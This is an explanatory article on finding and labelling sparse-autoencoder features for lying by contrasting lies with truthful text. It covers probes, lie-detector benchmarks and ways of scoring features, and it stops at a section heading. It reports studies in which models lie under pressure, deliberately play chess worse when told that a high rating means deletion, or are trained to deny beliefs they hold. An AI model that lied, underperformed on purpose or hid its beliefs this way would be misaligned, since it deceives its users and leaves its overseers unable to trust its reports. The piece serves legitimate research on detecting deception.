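# Naming sparse-autoencoder features by comparing lying and truthful text

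## What a sparse-autoencoder feature is and how it gets a name

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a few active units chosen from a very large set. Researchers call these units features and give many of them short verbal names. To look for features connected with lying, researchers run a language model on a set of lies and a set of truthful statements, pick out the features that respond differently to the two, and attach a name such as "deception" to the most promising. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Claude 3 Sonnet by the AI company Anthropic, which developed the model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) listed a reliable way to know whether a model is lying to its users among their long-term hopes. They added that their own work had not shown any feature to be useful for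 safety. How informative a name like "deception" is depends on what a feature is and how it got the name.

### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a result from the vector at each token and information from earlier tokens, then adds that result to the vector. The vector at one token after one layer is an activation, so a ten-token sentence in a forty-layer model gives four hundred activations. Each can hold much more than the identity of its own token. For example, the activation for the one-word answer "Yes" halfway through the model can hold information about the preceding question, the tone of the conversation and perhaps, if the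 model represents it at all, the fact that the answer is wrong.

Layers also contain neurons, single units that each output one number. Researchers first tried to understand models by describing what makes each neuron activate, but they often could not find a description that fitted. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) recounts the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models have such neurons too. *DUNE* (2026) describes one in a small version of Google's Gemma 3 that responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and another that responds to both web styling and conversational prose.

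The usual explanation is superposition, which *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model encoding more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If a model stores each concept as one of these nearly perpendicular directions, then each concept involves many neurons, which it shares with many other concepts. Templeton and colleagues treat both ideas, that concepts are directions and that there are more directions than dimensions, as hypotheses. If we accept them, the natural next step is to search for the directions instead of studying individual neurons.

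### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE does this search by compressing and rebuilding. It takes an activation `x` and computes from it a much longer list of feature values `f`, most of them zero. From `f` it then computes `x_hat`, its attempt to get `x` back:

```
f     = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x_hat = W_dec f + b_dec
```

The top line is the encoder. `W_enc` has one row for each feature, and multiplying that row by `x` measures how well the activation matches the feature's pattern. The bias `b_enc` shifts the result, which sets how strong the match must be for the feature to turn on. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature with a poor match is off. The bottom line is the decoder. `W_dec` has one column for each feature, called the feature's direction. To rebuild the activation, the decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value, adds up the results, and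 adds a constant offset, `b_dec`.

Training leaves the language model untouched and adjusts only the SAE's own weights, so as to make this quantity small on average over a great many activations:

```
loss = ||x - x_hat||² + λ · (f_1 + f_2 + ... + f_m)
```

The squared error measures how far the rebuilt activation lies from the original. The sum is the sparsity penalty. Every active feature adds to it, and λ sets its weight. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each feature's value by the length of its decoder column. Without that factor, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the values and lengthening the columns to match.

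In a toy example, activations have three entries, an SAE has four features, and the activation at "sorry" in "'I'm sorry,' she said" is `x` = (2, 3, 4). For simplicity, each encoder row equals the matching decoder column, and all biases are zero.

| Feature, with an invented label | Direction | Match with x | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct speech | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B, apology | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
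| C, legal text | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| D, narration | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | 0 |

Two features are on, and the decoder adds them up: 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 3, 4). The SAE has split one activation into some direct speech and a good deal of apology. The error is zero, and the penalty, which keeps the list of active features short, is 7λ. If λ is 0.2, a slightly inexact copy gives a lower loss. Lowering both values by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the squared error but takes 0.04 off the penalty, so with these directions fixed, training would settle on 1.9 and 4.9.

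The loss rewards units that rebuild activations accurately with few active at a time, and has no term for meaning or lying. Researchers hope that such units will match concepts people recognise, and Templeton and colleagues say plainly that their training objective is only a proxy for this. They trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals. They also had another Claude model write descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict activations from those descriptions, and found the features markedly easier to describe. Most features they checked did not closely match any single neuron, since for 82 per cent of them even the best-matching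 neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

In the same study, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the largest SAE had features for only about 60 per cent of them. A failed search for a lying feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has no representation of lying. The number of features for a concept also depends on the size of the SAE. The smallest SAE had a single "San Francisco" feature, which became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. So "the deception feature" of a model is always a feature of one particular SAE, and a larger SAE trained on the same layer might divide it into several. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes the general drawback that researchers examine the SAE, a second trained model, in place of the original one.

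Researchers disagree about whether SAEs are worth using. Cammarata argues that the field misread its evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main function. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) object in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs, like several other methods, can produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights.

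### Two routes to a name

The units in a trained SAE have numbers but no names, so a person or another language model has to give each feature a label, which is a short verbal name. Meng and colleagues distinguish two ways of connecting features with concepts, bottom-up and top-down.

Bottom-up interpretation starts from a feature. Researchers run the language model and the SAE over a large text collection, record the feature's value at every token, and collect the passages where it is highest, called its top activations. A person or a language model reads these passages and writes down what they have in common. Sometimes this is easy. In Templeton and colleagues, one feature's strongest activations are nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weaker activations include similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

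Other labels involve more judgement. The same study has a feature labelled "treacherous turns", a phrase that in AI safety usually means an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough to turn on people. The passages printed under it include a complaint about companies that bring in advertising once their platform is dominant, a warning that prosecutors can go back on their word, and a speaker's worry that a woman will run off once things go her way. The label fairly describes the betrayal of trust in these passages. But none of the five printed passages is about an AI, and a reader who saw only the label would probably assume they were.

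A label of this sort describes what makes a unit activate, which can differ from what the unit adds to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about a program for cracking passwords (John the Ripper) and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The machine-written description of what activates this neuron does not mention the name.

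Top-down localization starts from a concept and looks for features that respond to it. In the simplest version, a researcher writes one prompt about the concept and lists the features that activate most strongly. Templeton and colleagues found that such lists often fill up with features for punctuation, syntax or particular words. They got better results with sets of prompts, keeping features that were active on every prompt about the concept and discarding those that were also active on "negative" prompts about something else. This also worked with images. After they removed every feature that was active on a photograph of Taylor Swift, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active one left for a photograph of the bridge. They mostly used only a handful of prompts, but in one case they fitted a simple classifier to feature values on a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code.

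Comparing lying with truthful text is the same kind of top-down work, with lies as the prompts about the concept and truthful statements as the negative prompts. The two groups form a contrastive set, meaning they are meant to differ only in the property of interest. The comparison produces a ranked list of feature numbers without names, so researchers usually go back to the top activations to write the labels. Templeton and colleagues found that labels written by a language model made all their searches much more effective, and compared the labels to variable names in a program.

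Researchers who label a feature "deception" in this way use the contrastive set to pick the feature and a general text collection to name it. The general collection may contain very little of the model's own conversation. For example, the text on which Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs included no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users. Meng and colleagues also point out that bottom-up labels describe what a feature's examples share, which may not be what the feature itself represents. Top-down searches find only the concepts that people think to look for, as those people define them, and lying needs a careful definition.

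### Falsehoods and lies

A falsehood is an untrue statement, whatever the speaker believes. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is untrue and asserts anyway. Either can occur without the other. A woman who trusts a stopped watch and says it is three o'clock when it is four has told a falsehood but has not lied. A man who believes the last train has left lies when he tells a rival it is still at the platform, even if the train is running late and is still there.

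Language models produce many falsehoods that are not lies, for instance when they repeat an error from their training text. Other cases are harder to classify. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which a model of its type cannot do on request, and it replied as though it had complied. Whether this false reply was a lie depends on whether the model represented it as untrue, which we can't tell from the text alone. Among the features active just before the reply, the researchers noticed one labelled "internal conflicts and dilemmas", whose top activations describe people in quandaries. When they forced its activation to twice its usual maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget. This result is consistent with the first reply being a lie, but equally consistent with it being a stock polite reply whose truth the model had not represented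 either way. The feature's label also does not mention lying.

In the same paper, Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Knowing about lies takes only a representation of the idea, and any broad range of human writing used to train a model will include many stories of betrayal. Being able to lie means the model can produce a lie under some conditions, such as when a prompt pushes it to. Actually lying means telling someone, in real use, something the model represents as untrue. A feature that activates on a spy novel is evidence that the model knows about lies. The researchers were therefore not surprised to find features for deception, and were more interested in when these features activate.

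## Choosing the lying and truthful examples

A contrastive set can only pick out features that respond to some difference between its two groups, and two groups of text nearly always differ in more than one way. If the lies come from spy novels and the truths from an encyclopaedia, a search will turn up features for fiction, dialogue and suspense, and perhaps one for lying. Each extra difference is a confound, a property other than lying that could explain why a feature responds. Researchers have tried five main ways of pairing lies with truths, and each removes some confounds but leaves others.

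Much of the evidence on these pairings comes from probes. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's activations using labelled examples. It can use any direction that separates the two groups, whereas an SAE search is limited to directions the SAE has already learned. Both start from the same activations, so a confound that distorts the results of a probe can also distort those of a feature search. Studies often report performance as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truth, where 0.5 is chance.

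### True and false statements

The simplest set is a list of true and false factual statements. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) generates these from templates, such as the true "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and the false "The city of Hanoi is in Poland." The sentences share their grammar and topic but differ in whether they are true. The model processes them without anyone asserting them, so the false statements aren't lies, and a feature found with this set can mean "false" at most.

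A feature that separates true sentences from false ones may not represent truth, because true sentences are usually also more probable. Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of a city sentence and the log-probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B gave it. A feature for predictable text, or for names that often appear together, such as Beijing and China, would therefore also separate them well. For negated city sentences, the correlation reversed to −0.63. The most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

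Some earlier work had left negated sentences out. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier in 2023 on affirmative statements only, and Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed on statements with "not" inserted. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, worked out why. They approximated the activation at the end of a statement as

```
a ≈ μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P
```

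Here `μ` is the average activation for the topic, `τ` is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and `p` is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction `t_G` points from false to true for both kinds of statement, and `t_P` reverses for negated ones. Subtracting the false average from the true one gives 2(`t_G` + `t_P`) for affirmative statements and 2(`t_G` − `t_P`) for negated ones. Affirmative statements alone therefore give a mix of the two directions. Using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels `t_P` and leaves `t_G`. When Bürger and colleagues classified statements on unseen topics by `t_P` alone, they got most affirmative statements right and nearly all negated ones wrong.

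An SAE feature that pointed against `t_P` would look like a falsehood feature if all the examples were affirmative sentences. It would activate on "The city of Hanoi is in Poland", but also on "The city of Hanoi is not in Poland", which is true. Adding negated sentences exposes such a feature, but other confounds can remain. Marks and Tegmark point out that they cannot tell "true" from "commonly believed" because they used only uncontroversial facts.

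### One statement under two instructions

A lie needs a speaker, and researchers can supply one by giving the model a role. One of the two training sets in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues) contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the choice of instructions matters. Its default pair tells the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. In both cases the researchers insert the same reply, which begins "The blue whale is the". They discard the last five tokens of each reply, so the activations come from before the sentence turns out true or false.

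When the replies are identical, the groups can't differ in the reply's wording or truth, and the model has not told a lie in either group. The groups differ only in the instruction, which changes the speaker's role, the expected tone of the conversation, and whether the word "deceptive" appears in the text, so a feature for villains in fiction could pass this test.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer and 2.5 per cent for the facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0 per cent. The researchers then wrote pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion and white lies. Averaged over ten test sets, the default pair reached an AUROC of 0.689. Choosing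 the best of the 16 for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers could make that choice only after seeing the results.

The largest gain came on a set in which the model faces pressure to misstate facts it knows. The default probe scored 0.374 on this set, worse than guessing, and using a pair about giving the convenient answer raised the score to 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe responds to candour that doesn't fit the role. The default probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

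They conclude that probes of this kind detect an intent to deceive. Some of their evidence supports this, since probes trained on control instructions, such as instructions to tell jokes, scored texts differently than the deception probes did. But the training pairs cannot distinguish an intent to deceive from a role the model is playing, because the same instruction produces both.

### Answers from a model told to lie

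Text that researchers write may not match what the tested model believes. For example, Bürger and colleagues used the false statement "Indium has the symbol As", but a model that never learned indium's symbol has no basis for representing it as false. It is safer to have the model produce the answers and to check what it knows. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute did this in *Did you lie?*. They kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked each one again under a prompt that encouraged honesty and under one that encouraged lying. With 64 prompts of each kind, they collected about 5,000 answers.

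*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied SAEs to a simpler version of this design. The model sees a statement such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and has to reply "True" or "False". One prompt describes it as an honest assistant and asks for a correct assessment, and the other describes it as dishonest and asks for an incorrect one. The dishonest group now contains false answers to questions the model can mostly get right. But the answer, the role and the task all change between the two groups.

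In Llama-3.1-8B, the deceptive prompt shifted the average feature activations sharply around layers 10 to 15. The activations differed much less between a truthful prompt and a neutral one, which mentions neither honesty nor deception. The truthful prompt also gives the assistant a character, so adding a character probably did not cause the shift by itself. The dishonest character or the demand for a wrong answer could have caused it.

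Researchers also cannot assume that a model told to lie has lied. Long and colleagues report that, on simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B's replies matched the facts 97 per cent of the time under the truthful prompt and 10 per cent under the deceptive one. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 96 and 92 per cent. If researchers sorted Mistral's replies by prompt, the "lying" group would consist mostly of true answers. Accuracy figures also cannot show whether a false answer is a lie because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, a model asked to role-play may temporarily adopt the false belief.

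### Lies under pressure

A model may also lie without being told to. Bürger and colleagues used 26 scenarios from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), each in two versions. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent. In the first version, the agent badly needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and in the second, the house has no such problem. A buyer asks about bugs, and in both versions the model says it knows of none. The two replies are almost the same, but only the first is a lie. The versions also differ before the reply, in the sales target and the mention of termites. A probe built on `t_G` correctly classified 95 per cent of the clear-cut replies (49 lies and 55 truths), compared with 79 per cent for ordinary logistic regression.

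*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers and their collaborators, gathered such lies on a much larger scale, with about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. The researchers asked a question neutrally to record the model's stated belief, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a candidate lie. In one pair, the model has to find the best move in a chess position. In the truthful version, the model is told it is a strong player, and it picks the right move. In the other, it is told it will be deleted if its rating rises too high, and it picks a worse move. The two versions differ in the threat and in how they describe the model's skill, as well as in the answer. Not every lie in the collection is spontaneous, since the model is explicitly told to lie in one group of debate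 scenarios.

Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie included in the training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, hardly better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned. Transfer depended on surface resemblance. Training on one setting where models deny an ability helped with the chess setting, where they hide one, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Even with thousands of examples, the detectors apparently learned what each setting looked like. They are whole language models rather than SAE features, but a feature search on a single setting can fail in the same way.

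The labels may be part of the problem. When the researchers had GPT-5 check the candidate lies against fuller information, about 25 per cent of the labels changed. They also instructed it to count omissions and exaggerations as lies, which is broader than asserting something untrue. Cooney and colleagues found similar problems in an older benchmark, where a model counts as lying if it answers a question correctly in a harmless context and wrongly in a harmful one. When they had another language model check the answer key, its answers differed from the key for 13 per cent of the examples labelled honest and 34 per cent of those labelled lies.

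### Models whose belief researchers have checked

Researchers therefore need evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept three kinds in *Telling FIBS*. The conversation may clearly establish the fact, for example through the output of a tool the model used. The model may state the fact once researchers remove the pressure to deny it. Or the model may have had training that it could not have done well on without learning the fact. Comparing neutral and pressured answers gives evidence of the second kind, but the comparison fails if the pressure changes the belief. Hopkins and colleagues note that a model playing a company's spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in that role.

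Cooney and colleagues instead fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models, covering seven hidden behaviours. One version was trained to assume that the user is a woman and to use this when it is relevant, but to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Questions about the user's age or hair colour serve as truthful controls, because the model also denies knowing these and has no information about them. The lying and truthful examples therefore contain similar denials and, apart from honesty, differ mainly in topic.

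To check that the model held the belief, the researchers kept only replies in which its written reasoning showed it. They also set new tasks that involve the belief indirectly. For example, when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model chose feminine word endings for the speaker. On such tasks, the gender models acted on their trained belief in 60 per cent of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78 per cent for Qwen 3.6. These rates shouldn't be expected to reach 100 per cent, because a good answer often doesn't depend on the user's gender. The researchers also surveyed seven families of older models that others had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

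Detectors that had worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models:

| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

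Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of truths passed, so it depends on where researchers set the threshold. The instruction probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it ranked a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen truth 75% of the time, but at its threshold it barely separated the two. A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That result is partly circular, because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. They say some circularity is unavoidable, since showing that a model believes the opposite of its statement is already a form of lie detection, and a set built this way can't include lies that leave no trace anywhere.

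Hollinsworth and colleagues later got a much better result with larger probes and far more varied data. In their test, two models gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and the written reasoning was left out. Their best probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995. So the failures in the table reflect the limits of particular detectors and training sets, and do not show that the activations lack the information. The tested models had written almost none of the training data, so the result also qualifies the warning about text written by others. The researchers got around that problem by using mostly falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the conversation, which any competent model can recognise as false.

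### Separating the role from the falsehood

Many of these pairs change the speaker's role and the truth of the statement at the same time. Crossing the two gives four groups and lets researchers tell their effects apart. Suppose they insert a true or a false statement about Tokyo after an honest or a deceptive instruction, and average each feature's activation in each group. The features and values here are invented:

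| What the feature responds to | Honest role, true statement | Honest role, false statement | Deceptive role, true statement | Deceptive role, false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Deceptive role | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Falsity in a deceptive role only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Following the instruction | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The usual comparison sets false statements in a deceptive role against true statements in an honest one. This changes both role and falsity, and the features in the top three rows all show the same difference of 4. Researchers isolate falsity by holding the role fixed. Within the honest role, false minus true is 4 for the falsity feature and 0 for the role feature. They isolate the role by holding the statement fixed. For true statements, deceptive minus honest is 0 for the falsity feature and 4 for the role feature.

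The feature that needs both conditions scores 0 in each of these two comparisons, yet it most resembles a lying feature. To find it, researchers test whether falsity raises a feature's activity more in the deceptive role than in the honest one, which here gives (4 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 4. The instruction-following feature also passes this test, with (4 − 0) − (0 − 4) = 8, and only its activity on true statements in the honest role distinguishes it from the lying feature. Confusing the two is a realistic worry because, as Marks and Tegmark point out, a model that puts Paris in Egypt after being told to answer incorrectly is complying with a request.

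Even this design works only if each group contains the kind of example it is meant to contain. Suppose the model knows where Tokyo is, and researchers insert a false statement about its location in the honest role. That statement is hardly an honest mistake, and the model may represent it as a lie by a supposedly honest speaker. All four groups also need negated versions of the statements, for the reasons that Bürger and colleagues give.

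The experiment by Long and colleagues crosses truthful and deceptive prompts with true and false statements, but this doesn't separate lying from the role the prompt assigns. The model judges the statements rather than making them. Under the deceptive prompt, an obedient model calls the true statements false and the false ones true, so it lies about both.

FIBS, the dataset that Hollinsworth and colleagues built, has a different set of four groups. Most of its 163,016 transcripts start from an existing example, such as an honest or deceptive answer, and add a follow-up like "Did you answer accurately?" with a reply of "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, and "No" is the reverse. If the four combinations are equally common, neither the word "Yes" nor an earlier lie is enough alone to predict whether the last reply is false. This removes two likely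 shortcuts but does not separate falsity from role.

### Which tokens to measure

Researchers also have to decide at which tokens to measure the features. For single statements they usually choose the full stop. Marks and Tegmark justified this with an experiment on a prompt for judging whether Chicago is in Canada. They replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and recorded how far the model's output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The replacements that mattered were at the city name, the last word of the statement, its full stop, and the very end of the prompt. The last word is a worse place to measure than the full stop because its activations partly reflect the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for example, can cluster together whether or not they are true.

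In a longer reply, the lie can appear anywhere. Cooney and colleagues averaged the instruction probe's score over all the tokens of the reply. Averaging can hide an SAE feature that activates on only one false word in a reply of two hundred tokens, so the choice of tokens depends on how researchers combine the values into a score.

Long and colleagues measured activations at the last token before the reply. The reply's wording cannot separate the lying and truthful groups there, because the model has not yet written any of it. The activation can still hold the instruction, the role and the answer that the model is about to give, so a feature found there might equally mean "about to lie" or "told to lie".

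In the tests by Natarajan and colleagues, the choice of tokens explained only 0.6 per cent of the variation in performance. But their paired replies were identical and only the instruction differed, so the choice of tokens may matter more when the lie is in the reply. When Cooney and colleagues merely instructed a Qwen model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the probe averaged over the reply had an AUROC of 0.68. The probe applied to the yes-or-no answer to "Did you lie in the last message?" had an AUROC of at least 0.90, though the two probes also had different training data.

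## Scoring and ranking the features

After running the model on both groups, researchers have a value for every feature at every token they measured. For 400 replies of 50 tokens and an SAE with 65,536 features, this is about 1.3 billion values, nearly all of them zero. Researchers must reduce these to a short list of features worth examining, and their method largely determines which kinds of feature can make the list.

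### Filtering with a handful of prompts

The simplest method, used by Templeton and colleagues, keeps only the features that are active on every positive prompt and no negative one. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, for example by asking for examples of AIs pretending to be good. In one search they asked Claude 3 Sonnet a series of questions about itself and removed every feature that was also active on a similarly formatted question about the weather. This removed features for questions and for the chat format. The remaining features included ones for robots, destructive AI, consciousness and ghosts.

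This works for a handful of prompts but not for hundreds. A feature that activates on 90 per cent of lies has a 59 per cent chance of being active on all of five lies, but less than one chance in a billion of being active on all of 200. A single stray activation on a truthful statement also removes a feature, however strongly it responds to lies. With larger sets, researchers therefore replace the yes-or-no filter with a score:

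1. Run the language model on every lie and every truthful statement, and record the activations at the chosen tokens.
2. Encode each activation with the SAE to get the feature values.
3. Pool the values over tokens, so that each example has one number per feature.
4. Score each feature by how much its numbers differ between lies and truths.
5. Rank the features, and drop those whose difference could be due to chance, given how many features there are.
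6. Score the remaining features again on examples that played no part in the ranking.

### Pooling over tokens

Pooling turns a feature's values at many tokens into one value for the whole example, usually their average or maximum. The average measures how active the feature is throughout the reply, so it suits features for tone or topic. The maximum suits a feature that activates on one false word, because it keeps the strongest activation anywhere in the reply.

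Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used each feature's maximum activation in each text in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They were looking for reasoning features, but the same method works for lying. They chose the maximum partly because it depends less on the length of a text and on how often a word recurs. It still depends somewhat on length, because a longer text gives a feature more chances to activate. A feature that activates at random on 1 per cent of tokens will activate at least once in about 40 per cent of 50-token replies and 87 per cent of 200-token replies. If the lies are longer than the truthful replies, this feature will look like a lying feature. Ma and colleagues avoided the problem by cutting all texts to 64 tokens.

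The order of steps 2 and 3 also matters. Some researchers average the activations first and encode the average, which is much cheaper because the SAE runs once per reply. Suppose that, before the ReLU, a feature's value is +5 at one token of a reply and −1 at the other 49:

```
average, then encode:        ReLU((5 − 49) / 50) = ReLU(−0.88) = 0
encode, then average:        (5 + 49 × 0) / 50   = 0.1
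encode, then take maximum:   5
```

Encoding each token before averaging turns each −1 into a zero, so the one strong response still counts toward the average. If the averaging comes first, the 49 negative values cancel that response and the feature appears never to have been active. With a ReLU encoder, averaging first can lower a feature's value but never raise it, and it lowers the value most for features that activate on few tokens. Many of the features researchers are looking for are probably of this kind, since SAEs are trained to have few active features at each token.

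The habit of averaging activations first may come from work with probes, where it does little harm. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on the activations at single reply tokens, then scored each test reply from its average activation. For a linear probe, the raw score of the average activation equals the average of the token scores, but the ReLU breaks this equality for SAE features.

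### Five scores

After pooling, each feature has one list of values for the lies and another for the truths. Researchers have compared the two lists in at least five ways:

```
mean difference    = mean_L − mean_T
Cohen's d          = (mean_L − mean_T) / s
                     s² = ((n_L − 1)·s_L² + (n_T − 1)·s_T²) / (n_L + n_T − 2)
AUROC              = P(lie > truth) + ½ · P(lie = truth)
frequency ratio    = (freq_L + 0.01) / (freq_T + 0.01)
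maximum over mean  = max_L / (mean_T + ε)
```

L stands for lies and T for truths, `n` is the number of examples, and `s_L` and `s_T` are standard deviations. Cohen's d is the mean difference measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In the frequency ratio, `freq` is the share of examples on which the feature exceeds a threshold. This version of the ratio comes from Ma and colleagues, who set the threshold at the larger of 0.01 and half the feature's standard deviation on the baseline text. The 0.01 in the ratio and the small constant ε in the last score prevent division by zero. The last score comes from Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), which used it to choose features to delete from a small language model.

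The scores can disagree completely. Suppose researchers have 200 lies and 200 truths, and three invented features:

- Feature A averages 5.2 on lies and 4.0 on truths, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups.
- Feature B has a value of 8 on 20 of the lies and is zero on everything else.
- Feature C averages 5.1 on lies and 5.0 on truths, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups.

The table assumes that the values of A and C follow a bell curve and that ε is 0.01.

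| Feature | Mean difference | Cohen's d | AUROC | Frequency ratio | Maximum over mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 11 | 800 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

B ranks last by Cohen's d and first by the frequency ratio. Its d is low because its values on lies are uneven. Twenty values of 8 and 180 zeros have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2.4. Combining this with B's values on truths, which do not vary, gives an `s` of 1.7. The filter for features active on all lies and no truths would reject all three features. A and C are active on truths, and B is inactive on 180 lies.

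The mean difference favours features that take large values. A slight drift in a feature that typically runs in the hundreds can put it at the top of the list, above a feature that typically runs below 1. Cohen's d corrects for scale and favours features that differ consistently, even when the difference is tiny. Feature C gets a medium d from a shift of 2 per cent, which hardly changes what the decoder adds to the rebuilt activation. A small difference in average sentence length could cause that shift.

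AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so one very large activation can't dominate it. How it treats ties matters a great deal for SAE features, since most of their values are zero. B ties on 90 per cent of lie–truth pairs, and its AUROC of 0.55 comes mostly from counting each tie as half a win. The formula that Ma and colleagues print counts only strict wins, which would give B a score of 0.10 and make it look like a strong detector of truth.

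The frequency ratio favours features that rarely activate on truthful text, and doesn't account for how strongly a feature activates above the threshold. It can't detect feature A, which is active on nearly all the text and differs between lies and truths only in how strongly it activates.

Whether A or B is better depends on what researchers want from it. Flagging every statement on which A exceeds 4.6 would catch 66 per cent of lies but also flag 34 per cent of truths, whereas flagging those on which B is active would catch only 10 per cent of lies and none of these truths. If lies are rare in practice, B is the more useful detector, although with only 200 truths tested, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. B may also respond to only one kind of lie, which would make it easy to miss in a large mixed set, or to a phrase that happens to occur in 20 of the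 lies.

Kapelko's score is the hardest to defend. Kapelko describes it as measuring how much more frequently a feature activates on deceptive examples, but it does not depend on how often the feature activates on them. A feature that reached 8 on just one lie would get the same 800 as B, and the 800 depends on the choice of ε. Worse, the score is high for any rare feature. One that reaches 8 on two lies and two truths has a mean of 0.08 on the truths and scores about 89, far above A, although it does not distinguish lies from truths. Kapelko computed the score on 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements written by GPT-4, and a maximum over 1,000 statements is especially likely to reflect an outlier.

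Ma and colleagues found that ranking by Cohen's d, AUROC and frequency ratio gave largely the same top 100 features on Gemma-3-4B-Instruct. But before ranking, they kept only features with a d of at least 0.3, an AUROC of at least 0.6 and a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. This filter would have excluded B, which has an AUROC of 0.55 but ranks first by frequency ratio. The agreement therefore holds among features that already do reasonably well on several scores, and is little evidence about rare ones.

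All five scores evaluate each feature separately. Researchers can also train a classifier on all the features together and rank them by their weights. Moustafa and colleagues trained such classifiers on Gemma-2-27B, though they didn't rank the features. The classifiers detected lies about as well as ones trained directly on the activations, so the features together keep much of the information that a probe can use. The weights are harder to interpret as a ranking, because if two features respond to nearly the same thing, a classifier with a sparsity penalty may give one a large weight and the other none, and a slightly different sample could reverse them.

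### Differences that arise by chance

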